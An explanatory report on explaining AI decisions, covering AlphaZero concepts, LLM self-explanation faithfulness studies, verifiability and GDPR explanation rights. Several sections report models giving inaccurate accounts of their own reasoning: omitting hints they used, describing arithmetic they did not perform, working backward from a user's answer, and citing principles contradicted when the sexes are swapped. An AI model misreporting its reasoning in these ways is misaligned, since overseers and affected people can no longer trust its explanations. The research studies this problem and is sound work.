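An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each has won a world championship title. They first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Then they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no description of the concepts in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

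| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a terrible trade, and have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". The grandmaster's score on puzzles for this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

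Another concept involved valuing space on the board more than captured pieces. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle on this concept before the training, but rejected AlphaZero's choice in a similar puzzle afterwards.

Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept, since four people are too few for firm conclusions. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. The researchers had compared their student programs with others that trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison with people. The grandmasters may just have learned to expect strange-looking moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who look for such moves all the time. To pass Michie's third test, the study would have needed a second group of grandmasters who spent the same time on ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games.

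It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers admit that the idea shared by a concept's puzzles is not obvious, even to them. A player who has learned the concept from examples can use it but may not be able to teach it or say when it does not apply.

### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose new words for such concepts. Chess players can discuss a game quickly because they have words like "fork" and "pin". A good new word is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful often, as "doomscroll" is. It can also combine with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". New words also guard against wishful thinking. Researchers once found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would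 have reminded them that the network's version of sentiment probably differs from a person's.

To make such a word, Hewitt and colleagues add it to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the new word's list is the only part of the model they train. The training data are prompts that contain the word, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred answers more likely.

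Two of their three demonstrations use a new word to teach the machine a human concept. Gemma, a small Google model, never wrote answers of the requested length when asked for several hundred words, but often did when a new word replaced "ensure" in the request. When Gemma had to guess a secret number from 1 to 9, it kept saying 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of finding the number within 100 guesses. Random guessing would have a 69% chance within ten. A second new word, which stood for variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

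Only the third demonstration passes a concept from machine to person. Gemma graded its own answers, and the researchers trained a new word to mean what Gemma rated as good. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. The "good" answer to a request for a tiramisu recipe was effusive, and the "not good" answer was a refusal on safety grounds.

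Critics may say that ordinary language is enough, if necessary with longer descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions make conversation cumbersome, but their own example supports the critics, since "effusive, and not a refusal" describes what they found quite well. They also accept that a person can refer to a concept without understanding it. None of the demonstrations tested whether a person learned anything, so the proposal has not yet been tested in the way Michie wanted.

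### From chess to hospitals

Even a concept that people can learn may not be useful to them. AlphaZero plays as if its opponent will play perfectly, and it calculates far more than a person can. It also gains nothing by finishing a game quickly. Grandmasters have limited time and energy, so they often choose a simpler move that makes later mistakes less likely. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient has the same reason to prefer a simpler method.

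Some of what AlphaZero has learned may be impossible to teach. The study cannot show how much, because the researchers looked only for concepts that a simple weighted sum can detect and discarded those that their student programs could not learn. The people who learned the concepts were among the best players in the world, and they may need less help than anyone else to see what a set of examples has in common.

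Chess also makes it easy to tell whether the teacher is right, because AlphaZero wins its games. The filters check only that a concept is new to people and that a student can learn to copy the teacher. The asthma rule from the pneumonia records could have passed both tests, because it was surprising and a doctor could have learned it easily. The doctor could then have wrongly sent patients home. Before a hospital teaches its doctors a pattern that a machine has found, it needs evidence that patients do better when doctors act on it.

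## Letting language models explain themselves

Every method described so far needs a specialist to produce the explanation, by running SHAP, fitting curves or collecting chess positions. But a user can ask a language model directly to explain its own decisions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) notes that such self-explanations are easy to get, are in natural language and often convince users.

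Suppose a lender uses a language model to decide on loans, and an applicant sends her figures and a letter about her circumstances. An additive model could not read the letter. If the language model refuses her, she can ask why it approved her colleague, say which part of the answer she didn't follow, and ask what would happen if she paid off a credit card. Miller wanted explanations that people could question like this, and Berliner and Day wanted such an explanation for the moves of Thompson's chess program. But a language model will answer fluently whether or not its answer describes how it reached the decision.

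A language model's explanation of a decision is a self-explanation only if the same model made the decision. When the credit union's scoring model decides and a language model writes the letter, the language model is explaining another model's decision, and the letter's accuracy depends on the information the credit union gives the language model about the scoring model.

### Before and after the answer

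A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and each becomes part of its input for the next. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call the written steps a chain of thought. These steps can influence the answer, but the answer may also depend on things the steps leave out.

In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether language models' answers depend on their written reasoning. They cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and reworded them, as *Lie to Me* (2026) describes. If the written reasoning determines the answer, the answer should change. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes, so the answer did not always depend on the reasoning.

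Some companies show users only a summary of the chain of thought. That adds another source of error, because a summary can omit the step that mattered even when the full text contains it.

An explanation written after the answer cannot have influenced it. When the applicant asks why the model refused her, the model is continuing a conversation that already contains the refusal. The people who gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had not chosen were in a similar position. Such an explanation can still be accurate.

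### Cues that models leave out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a test that many researchers have used since. They asked a language model the same question with and without a cue that should not matter, such as a suggested answer. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the cue must have influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the cue. They found that models could write reasoning that justified the suggested answer without mentioning the cue.

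In 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of thought. According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* itself tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, and they acknowledged hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. The rate evidently depends heavily on the model.

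Stated reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked if X is bigger than Y and when asked if Y is bigger than X, giving a different argument each time. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

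Hint tests are limited, like the stockings experiment, because the researchers choose an influence that rarely appears in a normal explanation. A model that doesn't mention a hint might still correctly describe how it weighs income against debt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to study. The test couldn't detect bad explanations from a model that ignored every hint.

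### Adding 36 and 59

In hint tests, researchers infer what influenced a model by comparing its answers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a way to follow some of the computation itself. When the researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59, they found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other computed its last digit exactly, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Combining an estimate in the nineties with a last digit of 5 gives 95.

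But when someone asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. Nisbett and Wilson reached a similar conclusion about how people explain their choices.

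The same technique confirmed some of the model's stated reasoning. When asked for the square root of 0.64, the model computed the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, as it had written. For a harder problem, the researchers asked for five times the cosine of 23,423, which the model cannot calculate directly, and told it that the user had got 4. The model worked backwards from the user's answer and gave the cosine as 0.8, because five times 0.8 is 4. However, it wrote its steps as if it had calculated the cosine first.

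Even on short prompts, the tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed several hours to interpret the result for a few dozen words. A lender therefore could not use the method to check its refusal letters.

### Measuring how much an explanation helps

Mayne and colleagues set out to measure how good self-explanations are overall, which individual failures do not show. They tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next.

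In their experiment, a language model reads a record, such as a description of a patient, answers a question about it and explains the answer. A second language model, the predictor, then sees a similar record and predicts how the first model will answer. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it, and in both cases it knows the first model's original answer. The researchers compare the two accuracies:

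gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

They call this the normalized simulatability gain. Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. The gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that predictors did worse with the explanations.

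The study covered 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, with 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees who leave their jobs, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars. In every dataset except the dilemmas, the second record in each pair was a real one that differed from the first in at most two features. The researchers avoided inventing records because changing one detail at a time can create implausible people, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. Five language models acted as predictors, and the accuracies below are their averages. The last column gives the share of cases where all five predicted wrongly despite having the explanation.

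| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 0.31 | 5.8% |

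Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains from 0.11 to 0.37. The very small models explained themselves worst, but beyond a modest size, larger models were not consistently better. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference. For the Qwen models, the researchers could also compare the explanation written for the user with the full chain of thought. The explanation was more useful to predictors, perhaps because it was shorter, averaging 135 words compared with 722 for the chain of thought.

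The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model's confidence was high and by 4.5 points when it was low, even though high-confidence answers were not more likely to be correct.

The gain varied widely between subjects. It was 0.43 on the diabetes records but only 0.06 on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −0.30.

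The gain also depends on the predictor, and explanations help less when it is already accurate. The most accurate predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, went from 79.4% to 84.2%, a gain of 0.23, while the least accurate went from 65.0% to 76.9%, a gain of 0.34. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that the answer would change when it had stayed the same. One of them made this mistake on 35% of such pairs without explanations and on 18% with them, so part of the benefit came from correcting this tendency.

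### The car with failed brakes

One of the moral dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead every predictor. A self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a concrete barrier and kill its passengers, who are two male doctors, a male executive and another man. Or it can swerve and kill two female doctors, a female executive and another woman, who are crossing the road on a red signal.

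GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue into the barrier. Claude noted that the numbers and professions were equal and appealed to a principle of "not taking active measures to cause direct harm". GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on course is generally better than swerving into people. Neither explanation gave the victims' sex as a reason.

The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing the road. The stated principles apply equally to this case, so anyone who believed them would predict that the models would still choose to hit the barrier. Instead, both models chose to swerve and kill the men.

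Each model answered each question only once, so chance could account for any single reversal. To measure the overall effect of chance, Mayne and colleagues had two other models answer the questions repeatedly. An observer who knew a model's most common answer to every question would have achieved a gain of 0.78 for one model and 0.91 for the other. The explanations produced gains of 0.36 and 0.35, so chance did not cause most of the shortfall.

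A second case is closer to a loan decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive in the 1994 census earned more than $50,000. It gave her job as the main reason and did not mention her race or marital status. But it predicted that an otherwise identical woman who was Black and divorced did not earn more than $50,000. Because race and marital status were changed together, we can't tell which of them affected the prediction.

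Across all the income records, explanations were more likely to mislead when the second person differed in education or occupation, but not when the second person differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that misleading explanations arise mainly because models have trouble putting the important considerations into words, rather than because they conceal bias. This is a reasonable conclusion about averages, but it doesn't rule out concealed bias in an individual case, such as one applicant's refusal.

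### When people do the predicting

All of these predictors were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants saw a yes-or-no question that required some general knowledge, along with GPT-4's answer. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it.

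Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of only 0.05 by the formula above. Their confidence in their predictions rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A later section discusses whether such confidence leads people to accept wrong answers.

The explanations helped when they stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question, but not when the follow-up changed a condition they had not discussed. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to a wrong prediction. One participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

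When language models did the predicting in the same study, explanations seemed far more useful. They raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker predictor and 15 for a stronger one. It made little difference whether GPT-4 and the other models wrote their reasoning before or after the answer. But on the questions that people also judged, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in this kind of test. The human part of the study was small and used a model from 2023, so it cannot show how much people would learn from a newer model's explanations.

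*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem with using language models as predictors. They can do well by solving the task themselves. The predictors in the study had to anticipate the answers of small programs that sort texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. The researchers balanced the test so that half of the programs' answers were wrong, so always giving the correct category would score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the category names, so they anticipated many of the mistakes too.

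Adding explanations of the programs changed little. One explanation linked the category "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "D.D.S.", and another linked it with "Professor" and "Scholarship" and counted those words against it. Predictors did equally well with both. When the researchers replaced the professions with labels such as "Class 1", the best explanation by this measure just revealed which label stood for which profession.

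Mayne and colleagues' experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because they subtract the score predictors get without the explanation. But we can learn very little about an explanation from a high score with nothing to compare it to.

### Odd behaviour in ordinary conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied language models in real conversations with users, which are messier than test cases about patients or employees described by a dozen features. They built a system that looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the user's message in various ways and reruns the model to find the cause.

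One user's program contained a function called randomNum(max, min). When the researchers asked Gemma 3 27B to explain the program, it gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The names "max" and "min" had suggested a range that did not match the arithmetic.

Each such experiment tests whether a particular edit would change the behaviour, which gives a question with a known answer. The researchers asked two models, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behaviour, and gave the explanations to five other models that had to answer these questions. On average, the explanations did not help any of the five. Training the two models to write better explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse, because the new explanations were specific,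 confident and often wrong.

The researchers also tried three tools that turn a model's internal numbers into written descriptions, but these didn't help either. The descriptions often included both the relevant part of the message and the behaviour, but almost never the fact that one had caused the other.

A model's chain of thought can be wrong in the same way as people's explanations of their choice of stockings. When Qwen3-8B was asked to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave the show's popularity as its reason in its chain of thought. The show was first on the list, and when researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

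In another case, a user wanted an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator, but the model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 attempts. In its reasoning, the model planned the politics of the story but usually didn't mention how it would portray Wilson, the part it got wrong. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the peace-seeking version appeared only three times.

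Karvonen and colleagues think their result may differ from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. A model that classifies a patient can name the two or three features that mattered, and a reader can apply them to the next patient. Naming the one phrase in a long message that turned a comedy into a tragedy is much harder. Karvonen and colleagues also chose surprising behaviour, for which a commonsense explanation is more likely to fail. A lender's decisions would fall between these two kinds of task, since an application has both a table of figures and a letter.

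Neither study tested self-explanations from the strongest current models. Mayne and colleagues ran their experiments in January 2026, and companies have released stronger models since. Karvonen and colleagues used some of those later models as predictors, but they tested self-explanations only from the two Qwen models.

### Whether models know themselves better than outsiders do

Mayne and colleagues compared language models' explanations with those of outsiders, as Nisbett and Wilson had done with people. They replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, and checked whether predictors did worse.

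The models' own explanations produced slightly larger gains than explanations from outside models. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 0.36 with their own explanations and 0.32 with those from outside models. The advantage ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families, and it appeared even when the outside model was stronger.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave her job. In explaining why, GPT-5.2 emphasised that she had only recently joined, while Claude emphasised her low pay for someone of her age and education. The models then considered a second employee, who had been there longer and had a higher degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted both models' answers when they had each model's own explanation, but got both wrong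 when the researchers swapped the explanations.

This is the best evidence in the study that a model's explanations of itself contain something other models cannot supply, though other models' explanations still produced about nine-tenths of the gain. Some of the remaining gain could come from the model's chain of thought, which the other models did not see. But the Gemma models' self-explanations also had an advantage, and those models write no chain of thought.

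Mayne and colleagues take the advantage as a sign that models have privileged access to their own workings. There may be a simpler reason. A model that gives a lot of weight to an employee's time in the job may also tend to write about it, without any process that observes the decision and reports on it. The result for a user would be the same either way.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for privileged access in a different way. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on about 24,000 examples of how edits had changed the behaviour of one of them, then had both predict the effects of new edits on that model. If the model had privileged access to itself, its predictions should have been more accurate, but the other model did equally well. The result was the same with the roles reversed. An earlier study by Belinda Li and colleagues had found such an advantage for the same two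 models in tests with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues do not know why the results differ, but suggest that such effects may be fragile, or that their more varied task needs more training data to show an advantage.

### Predicting a model and knowing its reasons

Mayne and colleagues consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) judges explanations the same way and gives the example of a model that truthfully states, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'." This is a poor rule, but someone who knows it can predict that the model will refuse a harmless question about the Second World War if it contains that word, and will answer a dangerous question that doesn't.

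An explanation can pass this test and still be false. Claude's explanation that it adds 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 describes a different calculation from the one it performs, but both give 95. Someone who believed the explanation would correctly predict Claude's answer to every sum that Claude gets right, so the explanation would fail the test only on sums that Claude gets wrong.

A true explanation can also fail the test. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example in which a model correctly reasons that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more grams. This explanation is accurate, but it isn't enough for an observer to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because the observer also needs to know what the model has learned about the weight of a dollar bill. Similarly, GPT-5.2 explained one of its choices in the moral dilemmas by writing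 that it had chosen arbitrarily. That may well have been true, but it would not help an observer predict the next choice.

So a high gain is evidence that an explanation contains information about the model, but it doesn't show that the model reached its decision in the way described. How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. The applicant mainly wants to know what would get her a loan, and an explanation that predicts this correctly is useful to her even if the model reached its decision another way. A court deciding whether the model refused her because of her race needs to know the actual cause.

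Prediction is also the easiest part to check without an explanation because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, anyone who can run the model can change the input and see what happens. Self-explanations would be most valuable for questions that rerunning the model can't answer, such as whether it behaved well only because it had recognised a test. Success at predicting answers about patients and employees is weak evidence that an explanation would be right in those cases.

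A lender can still test a self-explanation the way the credit union could test the loan officer's reply, by changing the stated reason in the applicant's file and rerunning the model. This would catch a false reason but not a missing one, because a lender who reads an explanation that never mentions race has no cause to test the effect of changing the applicant's race.

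## Relying on tests and checkable evidence instead of explanations

A lender can rely on a machine's explanation of its own decision only after testing that explanation. Since testing is necessary anyway, some researchers conclude that explanations are the wrong thing to demand. They prefer to test the decisions directly and give people evidence that a decision is right, instead of an account of how the machine reached it.

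### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London contrasts this with bridge building, where engineers know most of the causes that matter and can justify a design by calculating from them. Medical knowledge is much patchier, so a good theory is weak evidence that a treatment works, and about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval.

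Trusting theories has also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they reasoned that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because cancer and deaths were more common in this group than in the comparison group.

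London adds that doctors' own judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for someone older or sicker than the patients in the trials relies on associations that nobody else can inspect. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the diagnoses those models miss. He proposes that regulators approve a model for a specific task, as they would a drug, after trials that compare it with ordinary care and measure what happens to patients. Hospitals would then keep checking its accuracy.

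London applies this to the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. The records show who died after treatment, so every patient's predicted risk reflects the care that such patients received. Deleting the asthma term fixes only one visible case of this problem. London would use the model only for tasks on which it has passed a test, and nobody had tested it for deciding whom to admit. This is a good way to determine what the model is fit for. But the team in the 1990s found the problem by reading a rule, whereas a trial of admissions might have found it by sending patients with asthma home.

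Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* by examining the faults of explanations. For example, a heatmap that highlights the cloudy part of a lung on an X-ray may reassure a doctor because she would have looked there too. But the map doesn't show what the network responded to in that area, and it might have highlighted the same place for a wrong diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues instead recommend rigorous validation, both on the kind of data the developers used and on data from elsewhere, and caution against requiring explainability for models in clinical use. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, still describes post-hoc explanations as unstable, only partly faithful and poorly validated in clinics.

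Even Srinivasan and colleagues, who want doctors and machines to exchange reasons, accept that some tools need no explanation. They mention ARDA, a Google tool that detects eye disease caused by diabetes. It helps sort patients in clinics where one clinician may see thousands a day, and it has been through a clinical trial.

Not everyone accepts the comparison with drugs. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against London's charge that preferring them is a prejudice. One weakness of the comparison is that an aspirin tablet is the same in every hospital, while a model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating patients differently. Regular checks would catch this eventually, but until then a doctor needs some way to notice when a particular prediction is wrong.

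### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more narrowly that when a person decides a single case with a machine's advice, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. Fok and Weld accept that explanations may help engineers find faults and auditors inspect a model.

Their main example is a maze. A person has to decide whether any route leads from the entrance to the exit, and the machine answers yes. With only that answer, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the machine also draws the route, the person can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall.

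Many problems in computer science have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, it can take an enormous search to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. Computer scientists call such a solution a certificate.

The check has limits even in a maze. If the drawn route crosses a wall, the person learns only that this route fails, and another might work. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them does not show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

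A cited source can work the same way. If a machine answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. Highlighting is much less useful when the question is whether a film review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the machine wrongly answers yes and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. A person who reads only the highlighted words won't learn that the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

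On this view, an explanation of a single decision doesn't need to be faithful. Claude gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but anyone who carries the 1 as Claude described can confirm that the answer is 95.

Fok and Weld support their claim with a table of 29 experimental tasks. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and all five produced synergy. Of the other 24, 21 produced none, and in the remaining three the machine's answers and confidence scores were enough to produce it without explanations. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) also fits their theory badly. In that study, people who saw similar past examples relied less on wrong advice and achieved synergy, although a similar example cannot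 prove that an answer is right.

### A proof too long to read

Mathematics has the most powerful checkers. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take a person more than a year and a half.

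*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed the result. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the step, or why.

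People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses, which are far shorter than the proof, because a checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what Riemann meant. Certification also doesn't show mathematicians the idea behind the proof, just as Thompson's table didn't show chess masters the idea behind its defence. But mathematicians who use the result do know that it is true.

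### Why a loan has no certificate

No checker can do this for a loan, because repayment depends partly on future events, such as an illness or a lost job. Fok and Weld imagine two applicants with identical records. The machine recommends lending to both, and one repays while the other defaults. The officer could not have predicted which one would default from any explanation based on their records.

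The example also raises a problem with the usual definition of over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. By that definition, an officer who approves both loans has over-relied on the machine in one case but not the other, despite doing the same thing in both. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the machine was more likely than the officer to be right, given what the officer could have known. If a person is right 60% of the time and a machine 99.999% of the time, it is sensible for the person to follow the machine, even when it turns out to be wrong.

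To follow this rule, people need to know how reliable the machine is on the case in front of them. If they know only its overall accuracy, they can only choose to follow it always or never, and neither policy can do better than the person or the machine alone, whichever is more accurate. A photographer does better with a camera's automatic exposure by trusting it in general and overriding it in snow, where it often fails.

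### The machine's record on similar cases

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can do the same with an AI system. They recruited 272 people online to judge whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year from facts such as their age, education and working hours. Each participant practised on ten cases and then judged 40 more for a cash bonus, learning after each one whether they had been right. Most had help from a model that was right on 80% of the cases.

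To tell people where the model was weak, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict which cases the model would get wrong. The tree sorted cases into groups, and participants saw how often the model had been right for the group that included the current case. These were the average scores:

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No help from the model | 78.0% |
| The model's suggestion | 79.0% |
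| Suggestion and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Suggestion, overall accuracy and record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the people who saw the model's confidence or its record on similar cases did significantly better than those without help. They got between one and two more answers right out of 40, but they did not report understanding the model better than the other groups did.

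In September 2026, some of the same researchers drew lessons for doctors from this experiment in *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues). They wrote that the record on similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, but the original results suggest the opposite. Behzad and colleagues chose the cases so that half of the model's eight mistakes came with a misleadingly high record. On those, the odds that people followed the wrong advice were 88% higher with the record than with the suggestion alone. Confidence scores misled people somewhat more, but the difference was not significant. When the record was low, as it should have been, the odds of following wrong advice fell by 45%.

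Over all eight mistakes, the record made no significant difference to how often people followed wrong advice. Its clear benefit was that it more than doubled the odds of people accepting correct advice. So a record is useful only if it is accurate, and the tree behind this one predicted the model's mistakes poorly, with 66% accuracy in a balanced test where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers also recruited the unaided group separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so its lower score could partly reflect who took part. Results were also mixed in the earlier *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), where people who learned how an AI behaved on particular kinds of cases did better on some tasks but not on one that used satellite images.

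### Reasons that a person can contest

Trials, certificates and track records help the people who make or use a decision, but they do less for someone who has lost a loan or their liberty because of it. If a bank proves that its model is right about 90% of applicants, a refused applicant still doesn't know whether it was right about her. Unless someone tells her that her debts counted, she has no reason to mention that she has already paid one off. A patient may be content with London's trials because patients and doctors usually both want the most accurate diagnosis, but an applicant and a lender can want opposite things, so the applicant needs grounds to challenge the decision.

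Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman whom the court calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency explained only that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it gave her suggested very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

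The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, so that she could give her side and contest the decision. In this report's terms, the explanation has to be faithful. It must also be concise and easy to understand, so an algorithm or a full description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. It lets a lender use a black box, but the lender must still explain the decision, however complex the model is.

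CK could not have checked such an explanation herself. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to give her its formula, her values and a list of scores covering a year, so that she could compare them. The Court of Justice instead ruled that a company must show information it considers secret, or that concerns other people, to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that trade secrets come first. A regulator with access to the model could rerun it on her record and check whether the explanation was true.

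This right applies only when the decision is fully automated, and the GDPR leaves criminal justice to a separate EU law. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make using the output of certain high-risk systems. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

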